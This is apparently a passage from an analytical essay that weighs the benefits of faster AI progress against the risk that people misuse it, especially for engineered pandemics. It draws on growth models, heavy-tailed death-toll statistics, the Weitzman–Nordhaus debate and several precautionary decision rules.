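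The most important omission is future people. Even a small concern for them changes the timing a lot. The same commenter showed this by supposing that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for later generations. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. The average person's life expectancy drops from about 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction falls from 19% to 6%.

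The go-or-no-go formula can include later generations too. Let *F* be the number of years that future people will live, divided by the number of people alive today. If a launch gives existing people 1,400 years instead of 40 and leaves *F* unchanged unless everyone dies, the cutoff is

1,360 ÷ (1,400 + *F*)

If the population stays constant for another 10,000 years, *F* is 10,000 and the cutoff falls from 97% to 12%. If the launch would add only ten years to existing lives, the cutoff is 0.1%. Superintelligence might also improve the lives of future people, which would raise these figures, but safer research might bring them the same improvements later.

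How much weight future people deserve is a moral question on which people have long disagreed. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* argues instead that nobody can predict effects over millions of years well enough to justify devastating losses in the coming decades. That is a strong argument against most plans for the distant future, but a weaker one against preventing extinction, because it is easy to predict that there will be no more people after extinction.

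Participants in the discussion also disagreed about what people want. One cited survey evidence that people don't find extinction uniquely bad, and argued that most care far more about living relatives than about distant descendants. Another replied that governments plan decades or centuries ahead for nuclear waste and the climate. Both can be right, since people can care less about future generations and still care about them. Even someone who counts only the living has reason to pay for safety, and Jones has since calculated that this can justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk.

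### From extinction to misuse

Jones's cutoffs and Bostrom's 97% apply to a one-time danger that would kill everyone. Misuse recurs and would usually leave most people alive. A 1% annual chance of an attack gives a 33% chance of at least one in 40 years, which happens to match Jones's best-known figure. But if each attack killed 10% of humanity, the average person's chance of dying in one over those 40 years would be about 4%. Survivors would keep most of the medicine and wealth AI had brought, and could change their policies after the first attack.

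In Jones's model, misuse is therefore better represented as a permanent increase in the death rate than as a one-time chance of extinction. The table shows the increase that would exactly cancel the benefit of 10% growth if AI brought no medical gains.

| Curvature (γ) | Acceptable one-time extinction risk | Break-even rise in the annual death rate | Deaths a year among 8.3 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
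| 1.01 | 35% | 0.73 points | 60 million |
| 2 | 4.9% | 0.10 points | 8.3 million |
| 3 | 1.9% | 0.04 points | 3.2 million |

The break-even in the middle row is close to Clancy's 0.13% to 0.15%, though he used different assumptions. Righetti's estimate of 12,000 added deaths a year from lone attackers is far below the break-even in every row, but the 3.1 million a year that Clancy derived from the tournament experts' forecasts is about the same as the break-even in the bottom row. If AI raises growth only from 2.5% to 3.5%, the break-even with γ at 2 falls to about 2 million deaths a year. That is below the figure based on the experts' forecasts, so by their numbers higher incomes alone might not be worth the risk.

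Jones's conclusion about medicine also applies to misuse. In his model, each percentage point that AI takes off the ordinary death rate offsets a percentage point of deaths from misuse. If AI halved mortality, the break-even death rate from misuse, with γ at 2, would rise from 0.10% to 0.60% a year, or about 50 million deaths. A much smaller medical gain would offset fewer deaths. For example, rapid progress might prevent 1.15 million deaths a year from three diseases by 2050, which would offset the same number of deaths from misuse.

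Bostrom's rule that waiting is worthwhile only while the danger falls quickly enough also applies to misuse, but the danger from misuse won't fall just because developers stop building larger models. It would fall only if someone used the time to improve safeguards. Bostrom considers the possibility that AI just short of superintelligence spreads the ability to make biological weapons. If this doubled the ordinary death rate, the best pause in the scenario described earlier would shrink from nine months to less than four, because people would be in danger while they waited. That result assumes superintelligence would end the danger. If more capable models instead made attacks easier, a longer pause would be better.

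Some misuse could still kill everyone, and the extinction cutoffs do apply to that part of the risk. Over 40 years, the annual extinction risks that Clancy derived for engineered pandemics add up to about 0.006% using the superforecasters' answers and 0.9% using the experts'. Both are below the cutoffs Jones calculates for 10% growth. But 0.9% is above the 0.5% risk that a planner who counts every generation equally would accept to double lifespans a century sooner.

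## How heavy-tailed harms change the expected value

Most of the calculations so far use a typical size for each catastrophe, such as 2.5 million deaths for an epidemic in Righetti's model, or 10% of humanity for a catastrophe in the LEAP survey. But epidemics differ in size by factors of many thousands, and a few enormous ones can account for most of the average death toll. A distribution like this is called heavy-tailed.

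### The same probability with different death tolls

The simplest heavy-tailed distribution is the Pareto law. If every event kills at least *m* people, then

chance that deaths exceed *x* = (*m* ÷ *x*)^*a*

The exponent *a* sets how quickly events become rarer as they get larger, and a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. When *a* is 2, an event with double the death toll is four times as rare. When *a* is 1, it is twice as rare, and when *a* is 0.5, it is only about 1.4 times as rare.

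In the 2025 biorisk study, the median expert's forecast for the annual probability of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 1.2 percentage points higher if AI matched top virologists. The table applies the Pareto law to that increase, with *m* set to 100,000 deaths. Any death toll above 8.2 billion, roughly the world's population, is counted as 8.2 billion.

| Exponent *a* | Median deaths in an epidemic | Mean deaths in an epidemic | Added deaths a year |
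|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 141,000 | 200,000 | 2,400 |
| 1 | 200,000 | 1.2 million | 14,800 |
| 0.5 | 400,000 | 57 million | 686,000 |

The probability of an epidemic is the same in every row. The median epidemic in the last row is less than three times as deadly as in the first, but the expected toll is nearly 300 times higher. When *a* is 1, epidemics that kill 2 to 4 million people are half as common as those that kill 1 to 2 million, but twice as deadly, so both groups add the same amount to the average. When *a* is 0.5, each deadlier group adds more than the one before, and without a cap the average would be infinite.

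About half of the mean of 57 million deaths comes from a 1-in-286 chance that the epidemic kills everyone. That chance is an artifact of the formula, which includes no biology and treats every result above the world's population as extinction. If the distribution ended at 8.2 billion, the mean would be 29 million and the added toll would be 344,000 deaths a year.

Even 686,000 deaths a year is far below Clancy's break-even of 11 to 12 million, and below the rough figure of 4 million for AI progress with a 14% chance of the rapid path. But multiplying 1.2 percentage points a year by a 1-in-286 chance of killing everyone implies an extinction risk of about 1 in 24,000 a year, which is harder to dismiss. In Clancy's realistic model, a year of science is worth about 11 days of the world's present well-being, so this risk would outweigh it if humanity's future were worth more than roughly 700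 years of present well-being.

AI could also make epidemics deadlier without making them more frequent. Suppose the annual probability stays at 0.3% but better models help attackers enough to lower *a* from 1 to 0.5. Expected deaths would rise by about 168,000 a year, but a survey measuring only the chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would show no change.

### Median against mean in the GovAI estimate

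Righetti's figure of 14,000 expected deaths a year with AI is the median of many random draws, 90% of which fall between 1,200 and 305,000. The top of that range is 22 times the median and the bottom is about a twelfth of it, so the mean must be well above 14,000.

If the draws are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, then

mean = median × *e*^(σ² ÷ 2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms. A 90% range spans 3.29 standard deviations, so σ is ln(305,000 ÷ 1,200) ÷ 3.29, or 1.68, and the mean is 4.1 times the median, about 58,000. The same method raises the baseline from 2,000 deaths to 8,000. AI then adds about 50,000 expected deaths a year instead of 12,000. Clancy's break-even is still more than 200 times higher, though no longer a thousand times.

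The reviewers of Righetti's model gave a lower median of 8,000, but a wider range relative to that median. Under the same assumption, their mean is about 45,000, so they disagree with Righetti much less about the mean than about the median.

A government needs the mean because it wants to know how many deaths to expect across all the possibilities. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI adds 1,000 deaths a year and a 10% chance that it adds 1 million. The mean is about 101,000. The median is 1,000, and it would still be 1,000 if the worse figure were 1 billion. A health ministry can also add the means for epidemics, blackouts and chemical attacks to get its total expected losses, which it couldn't get by adding the medians.

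The drawback is that the mean depends on the least certain part of the distribution. With a σ of 1.68, the top 5% of draws account for about half of the mean. A reader could therefore halve the estimate by rejecting those draws as absurd, or easily double it by assuming a wider range.

The range may well be too narrow, because Righetti's model leaves out most of the far tail of severity. It gives an epidemic a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths. A lognormal distribution with that range has only a 1-in-2,000 chance of exceeding 100 million. Righetti compared several published severity distributions, and most implied an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowered those averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

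### How heavy the tail of past epidemics is

Cirillo and Taleb's *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) compiles death toll estimates for 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll is 76,000 and the mean is 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for nearly 40% of the combined toll.

A standard fit to such data would imply an infinite average toll, which is impossible because an epidemic can't kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretched the scale so that the world's population corresponds to infinity, fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to the stretched data, and converted the result back. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, this gives a mean of 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the raw data. The fitted mean is higher because it accounts for possible epidemics worse than any on record.

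Their estimate corresponds to an *a* of about 0.62. It barely changed when they randomly varied every death toll by up to 20%, or dropped up to seven epidemics at random. But only about 25 epidemics passed the 200,000 threshold, so the statistical uncertainty is large. In the earlier example, an *a* of 0.62 gives about 236,000 added deaths a year. Values of *a* within one standard error of 0.62 give between 25,000 and 933,000.

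The shape of the distribution is also uncertain. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, showed that a lognormal distribution cut off at 1,000 deaths fits the whole data set well. A power law that starts at 33,000 deaths, with an exponent of 0.344, looks almost the same over the observed range but gives higher probabilities to the most extreme events. For epidemics that kill more than 33,000 people, with the toll capped at 8.2 billion, Corral's lognormal implies a mean of about 23 million deaths. The power law implies about 174 million, so the mean, which is the number that matters for policy, differs more than sevenfold between the two.

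Cirillo and Taleb recommend basing this kind of decision on the extremes rather than on averages from epidemiological models. That is good advice for someone building a hospital system, who needs to know how bad things might get, but it is less useful for comparing harms with benefits, which still requires an average.

### Whether history applies to engineered threats

Cirillo and Taleb also scaled the death tolls to today's population. On that scale, seven of the 72 epidemics would have killed more than 100 million people, and the Plague of Justinian and the Black Death more than 2 billion each. Five of the seven happened before 1600, when nobody had antibiotics or vaccines or knew that germs cause disease. Forecasting a modern epidemic from the share of humanity those epidemics killed probably overstates the chance of extreme death tolls.

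An attacker's virus could be more or less deadly than natural ones. Righetti notes that attackers might choose the virus that is easiest to make over the deadliest, but that the mildest outcomes are less likely because they intend harm. For the historical pattern, Righetti uses a 2021 study by Marani and colleagues, which found that a Pareto distribution fits epidemics since 1600. Forecasters in the 2025 biorisk study, especially the subject experts, thought human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were far rarer than that distribution implies. Righetti suggests that they may think such a virus is very hard to design. If so, their view holds only as long as AI doesn't make the design much easier.

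Terrorism has a lighter tail. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) reports that attacks with at least 10 deaths follow a power law equivalent to an *a* of about 1.4. At that exponent, the median such attack kills 16 people, and the mean is finite, at 35. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* found that this pattern held despite the fall of communism, the end of particular terrorist groups, and changes in weapons and technology.

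That stability is a reason to think small attacks can help predict large ones. A 2009 report for the US Department of Defense used a power law to estimate that an attack as deadly as September 11 had a 23% chance of happening between 1968 and 2006. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) point out that the report's model predicted that 4.0% of fatal attacks would kill 10 or more people, when 7.5% actually did. They recommend fitting the power law only to the 994 attacks of that size. That fit has an *a* of 1.4 and gives a chance of roughly 30%, so September 11 was less of an outlier than it seemed.

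Extending the same curve to 100,000 deaths gives about 0.006% a year, a fiftieth of the 0.3% in the 2025 biorisk study. That goes far beyond the data, since the deadliest attack on record killed about 3,000 people. Nearly all the attacks involved weapons such as bombs and guns, which harm only people nearby, while a virus spreads from person to person. Past terrorism is therefore better evidence of how often people try to kill many others than of how many an engineered virus would kill. Epidemics are the closer comparison for severity, even though they happened long ago.

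### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that heavy tails can make an expected-value calculation break down. His example was climate change, but his theorem is general. It concerns how much a society should give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the distant future, when a disaster may have left it very poor.

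The first premise is that people are risk-averse, so an extra dollar is worth more to them the poorer they are, and its value grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero. If the curvature γ in Jones's model is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone who has lost half their consumption, and 10,000 times as much to someone who has lost 99% of it.

Weitzman's second premise is that people have only a limited number of observations from which to learn how widely outcomes vary. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve. If people knew the curve's width, they could ignore the chance of enormous losses. Because they have to estimate it, they must average over all the curves that fit the evidence, including some very wide ones. The average is a Student-*t* distribution, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has a heavy tail.

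Finally, Weitzman assumes that nobody has prior knowledge that firmly limits the losses.

The probability of a disaster that lowers the logarithm of consumption by *z* shrinks like a power of *z* as *z* grows, while the value of an extra dollar to the survivors grows exponentially. Exponential growth eventually overtakes any power, so the expected value of a guaranteed extra dollar is infinite. More evidence makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount of evidence makes the expected value finite.

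Weitzman doesn't think a society should give up everything, so he puts a floor under consumption, based on how much people would pay to reduce the chance of civilization's end. If civilization's survival is worth 100 times a year's consumption, the floor is 1% of today's consumption. If it is worth 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1%, and an extra dollar there is worth 100 times as much as at the 1% floor. His theorem is that the amount worth giving up rises without limit as the value of survival does. In practice, this means the amount depends on the value of survival, which nobody knows.

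The premise about learning fits engineered pandemics even better than it fits the climate. Scientists have long records of carbon dioxide and temperature, but nobody has observed a deliberate epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The premise that losses have no limit fits less well, because deaths can't exceed the number of people alive.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in 2009 that the theorem needs conditions that often don't hold. He set out the argument more fully in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

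He first objects to the assumption that the harm from losing all consumption is infinite. Suppose a society could deflect an asteroid for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's assumption, it should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000. In practice, societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would cost too much. If the harm from ruin is very large but finite, the expected harm is finite too.

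Nordhaus also argues that the theorem applies only if the tail is heavy relative to people's risk aversion (γ). To see how heavy the tail is in practice, he measured falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and found power-law exponents mostly around 4. Even for an exponent of 3, he calculates that γ would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to apply, well above the 2 that Weitzman uses.

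The margin is smaller than a γ threshold of 4 suggests. Total expected well-being becomes infinitely bad at that threshold, but the theorem concerns the value of an extra dollar, which becomes infinite once γ reaches the exponent itself, in this case 3. For the worst slumps, Nordhaus's estimates of the exponent are only about 2.3. The data also cover single countries, whose neighbors could send aid or keep trading with them. In a global pandemic, every country might need help at once.

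His other objection is that the theorem leaves out policy. If no available policy could prevent the very worst outcomes, they are equally likely whatever a government does, so they don't affect the choice between policies. This matters for a pause because it could remove only the part of the tail that new models would add, and that part could be thin even if the whole tail is heavy.

### What a limit on losses changes

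Nordhaus proposes a simple check, which he illustrates with building codes. A planner who considers only earthquakes likely to happen once a century might ban buildings within 100 meters of a fault. The planner then repeats the analysis with the thousand-year earthquake, the ten-thousand-year earthquake and so on. If the safe distance levels off, extreme events can affect the answer but the calculation still works. If the distance keeps growing, to 200 meters, 400 meters and beyond, there is no best policy. Nordhaus calls this "strong tail dominance" and cites work by Costello and colleagues showing that it cannot happen when the uncertain quantity has an upper limit.

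The same check works for the pandemic example. This table gives the added deaths a year for different limits on the death toll of a single epidemic.

| Highest possible toll | *a* = 2 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2,400 | 9,500 | 75,000 |
| 1 billion | 2,400 | 12,300 | 239,000 |
| 8.2 billion | 2,400 | 14,800 | 686,000 |

When *a* is 2, the limit makes no difference. When *a* is 0.5, raising the limit from 100 million to 8.2 billion multiplies the result by nine. Every row is finite, so Nordhaus is right that the expected value can still be calculated. But Weitzman had already answered in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that removing the infinity doesn't remove the difficulty, because the result then depends on how the analyst cuts off the tail. Nobody knows whether an engineered virus could kill a billion people, and the answer changes the estimate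 in the last column by hundreds of thousands of deaths a year.

If future generations also count, the possible loss can exceed 8.2 billion lives. If the population would otherwise stay constant for 10,000 years, with lifespans of 80 years, extinction would prevent about a trillion lives. At the 1-in-24,000 annual risk in the heaviest-tailed example, the expected loss is about 43 million lives a year, more than 60 times the 686,000 deaths among people now alive.

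### Benefits with a heavy tail

The benefits of AI may have a heavy tail too. The median LEAP expert gives a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies will grow by 10% or more in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and Bostrom imagines lifespans of 1,400 years. Counting the worst pandemics but not the best cures would bias the comparison.

However, the risk aversion behind Weitzman's theorem also means that very large income gains add less welfare than very large losses remove. In Jones's model with risk aversion (γ) set to 2, unlimited wealth raises the value of a year of life by only a sixth, while death removes all of that year's value.

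The benefit of longer lives has no such ceiling in that model. About 62 million people die each year. If continued progress has even a 1% chance of ending nearly all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would add about 620,000 expected deaths. That is close to the 686,000 added deaths a year in the heaviest-tailed pandemic example. Nobody has good evidence for either the 1% chance or an *a* of 0.5 in engineered epidemics.

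A delayed cure can still reach later generations, but extinction would mean there are none. If only people now alive count, the harmful and beneficial tails may roughly cancel. Including later generations makes the harmful tail weigh much more, unless a pause in AI progress could become permanent.

### The charge of fanaticism

Nordhaus's asteroid example illustrates a wider objection to expected value, which philosophers call fanaticism. If there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be, a large enough harm outweighs any ordinary loss, however unlikely the harm is. Suppose a government can either save a million people for certain or reduce the chance of losing 10^25 future lives by one in 10^15. The second option saves 10 billion lives in expectation, so a strict expected-value rule requires the government to let the million die.

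Most people find that conclusion unacceptable, and it is also useless in practice. Nobody can tell whether a probability is one in 10^15 or one in 10^20, yet the lower figure would reverse the choice. Equally remote possibilities also count against a pause, which might delay a vaccine that would have saved humanity from a natural plague. If possibilities this remote decide the matter, the result depends on which ones the analyst happened to think of.

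One response is to limit how much any outcome can count, as Weitzman does with his floor under consumption, so that a small enough probability always has a small effect. But then additional deaths hardly matter beyond some point, which is hard to justify to the people who would die. Another response is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, but then a government could ignore a serious danger by dividing it into enough small ones. For example, a thousand separate risks of one in two million add up to a risk of about 1 in 2,000.

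The objection about relying on tiny probabilities doesn't apply to most of the misuse estimates, such as forecasts of 0.3% or 1.5% a year. People pay to avoid everyday risks as small as the 1-in-24,000 extinction risk. At $10 million per statistical life, removing that extinction risk would be worth about $420 a year to each person exposed. Someone can take it seriously without giving any weight to future generations or to odds of one in 10^15.

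Fanaticism is a fair objection when almost all of the expected harm comes from a tiny chance of losing a vast future. The superforecasters' extinction risk of 1 in 625,000 a year matters little if the future is worth a thousand years of present well-being, but it would decide the verdict if the future were worth a billion years. An analyst can show how much the verdict depends on such numbers by repeating the calculation with different cutoffs, as Nordhaus did for earthquakes. Weitzman likewise wanted economists to try many assumptions about the extremes and tell politicians plainly when the answer changes. In the pandemic example, counting only people now alive gives an added toll below 4 million deaths a year at every cutoff in the table.

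## Precautionary rules and the case for setting expected value aside

Some philosophers and lawyers think that a government facing a possible catastrophe of unknown probability should follow a precautionary principle instead of multiplying probabilities by deaths. A precautionary principle is a rule that allows or requires action against a serious possible harm before anyone knows how likely it is. The name covers several quite different rules, ranging from the mildest, which would hardly change AI policy, to the strictest, which could stop frontier AI altogether.

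### Uncertainty is no reason to wait

The weak version of the precautionary principle comes from the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration. Where damage could be serious or irreversible, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Precautionary Principles*).

AI misuse easily meets that condition. Under this rule, a government could require screening of synthetic DNA orders without first proving that an AI-assisted attack will happen. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a similar position. It recommends that policymakers draw on prediction and modeling as well as observed harms, and that they balance AI's benefits against its risks.

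The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers the weak rule trivial, because nobody demands absolute proof before acting. But regulators long disregarded the danger of asbestos because scientists had not yet proved that it caused lung disease. The rule also bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that forecasts of extinction are too unreliable to justify burdensome restrictions on AI. Even if they are right, that unreliability would be a poor reason to refuse cheap precautions. Deciding which measures are cost-effective still requires an estimate of the harm they would prevent, so the weak rule adds to an expected-value calculation rather than replacing it.

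### Making developers prove safety

At the 1998 Wingspread Conference, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on a stronger version of the precautionary principle. It says that when an activity threatens human health or the environment, society should take precautions even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and that the activity's proponents must bear the burden of proof. Under this rule, an AI developer would have to show that a new model won't help anyone start a pandemic.

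No developer could show that. Suppose a company wanted to prove that its model raises novices' success rate in the laboratory by less than one percentage point from the 6.6% that Active Site measured without AI. Even if the true gain were zero, the company would need a trial of about 15,000 people, a hundred times as many as Active Site recruited, to have an 80% chance of proving this at the usual 5% significance level. In Righetti's model, a gain of one point among STEM graduates would still add nearly 800 expected deaths a year.

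The main objection is that delay also causes deaths. On the LEAP panel's median forecasts, reaching the rapid path a year late would lead to 1.15 million more deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria by 2050. A pause therefore also threatens human health, and its supporters can't prove that it is safe, so the strong rule, applied consistently, forbids both continuing and pausing. Sunstein has made this argument against strong precaution in general, since regulating and not regulating both carry some risk.

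The best reply to objections to precautionary rules is to limit the rules to catastrophic and irreversible harm. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, defends special precautions against worst cases for three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and sometimes nobody can assign probabilities. Only the lack of probabilities is a reason to set expected value aside, since the other two are reasons to calculate it properly.

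Limiting the rule this way breaks the tie only if a pause could not itself cause a catastrophe. Measured by death toll, it could, because 1.15 million deaths is above the one-million threshold in the MIT survey. Those deaths would also be irreversible. A pause differs from extinction in that it can end. The reply therefore works when the risk is extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization, provided that the pause does end, but not when the risk is an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people.

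Some also defend precaution on the grounds that a government's duty not to harm its people is stronger than its duty to help them. It is unclear whether this principle favors precaution, because terrorists would carry out an AI-enabled attack, whereas the government itself would impose a pause in AI development that delayed a medical treatment.

### The least bad worst case

Maximin is a rule for choosing without probabilities. The decision-maker picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) repeats an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in which one option brings either $100 or a bullet and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds should take the second.

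As a general rule this is absurdly cautious, so Gardiner, adapting an argument by John Rawls, recommends it only under four conditions:

- Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

An engineered pandemic that ended civilization would be unacceptable, and the tournament forecasters considered it possible but very unlikely. The other two conditions are harder to meet.

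Sunstein thinks regulators are rarely completely ignorant of probabilities. More often, they face what he calls bounded uncertainty, where they know only that a probability lies within a range, such as 1% to 5%. A break-even calculation may then be enough. If a technology costs society $500 million and its benefits are worth between $600 million and $500 billion, banning it would be a mistake even if the benefits were at the bottom of that range.

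Even the top of Righetti's range for lone-wolf epidemics is far below the rough break-even for AI progress, so anyone who accepts the range doesn't need a more precise estimate to reach a verdict. For extinction, the annual risks that Clancy derived from the tournament run from 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 4,375, and the verdict can depend on which figure is used. Gardiner's condition about probabilities therefore nearly holds for extinction, but not for smaller epidemics.

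The condition about gains clearly fails for a pause, which could result in millions of deaths if it became permanent. Sunstein likewise warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Measures that give up little, such as DNA screening, do meet the condition. But they would be justified under almost any sensible rule, which is why some critics call maximin trivial in the cases where it is plausible.

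Even if all four conditions hold, somebody could still use an existing model or a state laboratory during a pause to make and release a virus that killed everyone. The worst outcome would then be the same with or without a pause. Maximin ranks options only by their worst outcomes, so it would give no reason to prefer either one.

Using maximin for every danger could also bankrupt a government. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and many extremely bad hazards that are up to 90% likely. Paying to eliminate the catastrophes of unknown probability might leave no money for hazards that are very likely to happen. He still accepts strong protective measures when the probability of a catastrophe is truly unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He thinks the decision should depend on how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives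 and how much society gives up to avoid it. It is often possible to judge both roughly without probabilities.

### Risks of ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that nobody should take an action with a genuine risk of ruin, meaning total and irreversible harm, for humanity or the planet, however small the risk and however large the benefit. Their rule is narrower than the Wingspread version because it covers only harms that can spread through a whole system and have a heavy tail. They leave everything else to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

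For example, they would not apply it to small-scale nuclear power, because an accident would do local damage and engineers have studied the risks extensively. They would apply it to genetically modified crops, which can crossbreed with wild plants and spread out of control. Sunstein remarks that nuclear power and modified crops, which other writers have used as examples for maximin, now look badly out of date as examples. This is a reason to be modest about applying such rules to new cases.

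On these criteria, fraud, ransomware and regional blackouts fall outside the rule. A contagious virus spreads through a whole system, but humanity would recover from an epidemic with 2.5 million deaths. The rule therefore applies to AI misuse only if AI adds a genuine risk of extinction or permanent collapse.

Taleb and colleagues argue that even a tiny risk of ruin leads to certain ruin if people keep taking it. At an annual extinction risk of 1 in 4,375, humanity would have only a 10% chance of surviving for 10,000 years. But ruin is certain only if the risk doesn't fall fast enough. If it declined steadily, halving every century, the total risk over all future time would be about 3%.

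Taleb and colleagues also argue that harm lasting forever is infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh any chance of it. This argument has much the same difficulty as the similar infinity in Weitzman's theorem. A pause also carries some chance of extinction, from existing models, nuclear weapons or a natural plague, so by the same reasoning it would be infinitely bad too. Taleb and colleagues answer that life has survived natural shocks for three billion years, which suggests that natural risks of ruin are practically zero. That is a good answer about plagues, but it doesn't cover dangers that people have already created. Someone who puts avoiding extinction above everything else still has to judge whether AI progress makes it more likely overall, by helping attackers, or less likely, by speeding up vaccines, and that requires the probabilities that the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

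On forgone benefits, they reply that accepting genetically modified crops to prevent famine is like playing Russian roulette to get out of poverty, especially since better economic and agricultural policies could reduce hunger. The argument is convincing when there is a safer route to the same benefit. There is one for tuberculosis, but there may not be one for diseases that nobody understands well.

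Taleb and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that distrust of models should make people more cautious about ruin, since greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor think published estimates of extinction risk are probably too high. But if a forecast of 1 in 625,000 is uncertain, the true risk could also be much higher.

### Expected value as a default

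In *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, the philosopher Thomas Douglas examines how much of the expected-value approach can be kept given the usual objections. The paper concerns dual-use research, where a choice that makes beneficial use more likely also makes harmful use more likely.

He imagines a scientist whose project on a flu virus has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5% chance of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected value in lives is

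0.5 × 5,000 − 0.05 × 100,000 = −2,500

so the scientist should not start. The project would break even if the chance of an attack were 2.5%.

To keep the example simple, Douglas assumes that nobody else would make the discovery. In practice, someone else might make it even if the scientist abstains. If a rival team had an 80% chance of making the same discovery anyway, the expected loss from going ahead would be 500 lives instead of 2,500. Abstaining would still be better, but it would achieve much less. An AI developer with close competitors is in a similar position.

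Douglas then considers six criticisms of expected value, including that no scale may capture everything that matters and that the probabilities may be little more than guesses. He responds that expected value can still be an imperfect guide, which people may override for reasons the calculation omits. People may also make biased estimates, or put more into the analysis than it is worth. In that case, he says, they could follow simple rules or leave the work to an expert committee, and use expected value only to judge which procedure leads to better choices. If people are known to underestimate extreme disasters, the procedure could give those disasters extra weight.

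The last two criticisms are more fundamental. If publishing a result has a 50% chance of doing some good and a 50% chance of doing equal harm, its expected value is zero, the same as not publishing. Many people would still think it right not to take the risk. Many also think it matters who does the harm. A scientist neither intends an attack nor carries it out, so perhaps the deaths should count for less in the scientist's decision. A government would find that discount hard to defend, because it has a duty to protect people from attackers.

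Douglas argues that even if these criticisms succeed, which he leaves open, expected value can remain the default, and anyone who wants to depart from it should give a reason. This is a sensible way to assign the burden of proof. A supporter of precaution can still give catastrophes extra weight, but has to say how much.

### Keeping options open

Expected-value reasoning can also justify caution. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. Waiting has value because it lets them decide with better information, which they can't do once they have taken an irreversible step.

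In the 1970s, after learning to combine DNA from different organisms, biologists voluntarily put off some experiments until a conference could agree on safety guidelines, although nobody had yet come to harm (Sundaram, *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, 2023). The conference met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and matched the level of containment to the estimated risk of each experiment. Its recommendations became the basis for much of the regulation in the United States and elsewhere. But the agenda left out biological warfare, so Asilomar is a better precedent for preventing accidents than for preventing misuse.

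Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, build a model of how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that speeds up growth but might turn out to be disastrous. If disaster strikes, some industries that use the technology can't switch back. An industry should adopt it only when

gain this year > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss if locked in

Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the annual rate at which it would strike if one is, and *η* is the chance that the industry couldn't switch back. In the example, *μ* starts at 20%, *λ* is 5% and *η* is 50%. The product is 0.5%, so the gain this year must exceed 0.5% of the loss from being locked in. Each year without a disaster lowers *μ*, which falls to about 8% after 20 such years.

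Acemoglu and Lensman find that the best pace of adoption in their model is very slow. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%. Faster growth leads to slower adoption because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. When the damage is small compared with the technology's output, faster growth favors faster adoption instead.

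The long waits depend on the example's other assumptions. It assumes that old and new technologies start out equally productive, so early adopters gain almost nothing, and that the annual damage in an affected industry is one to five times its output. It also assumes that people learn quickly just by waiting. Suppose *λ* were 1.2%, the added annual risk of an epidemic in the 2025 biorisk study. Twenty years without a disaster would then lower *μ* only from 20% to 16%, and each year of use would be less dangerous too, so there would be less reason to wait. Researchers can learn about misuse faster from laboratory trials than from the absence of attacks. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might itself teach people about the risks, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

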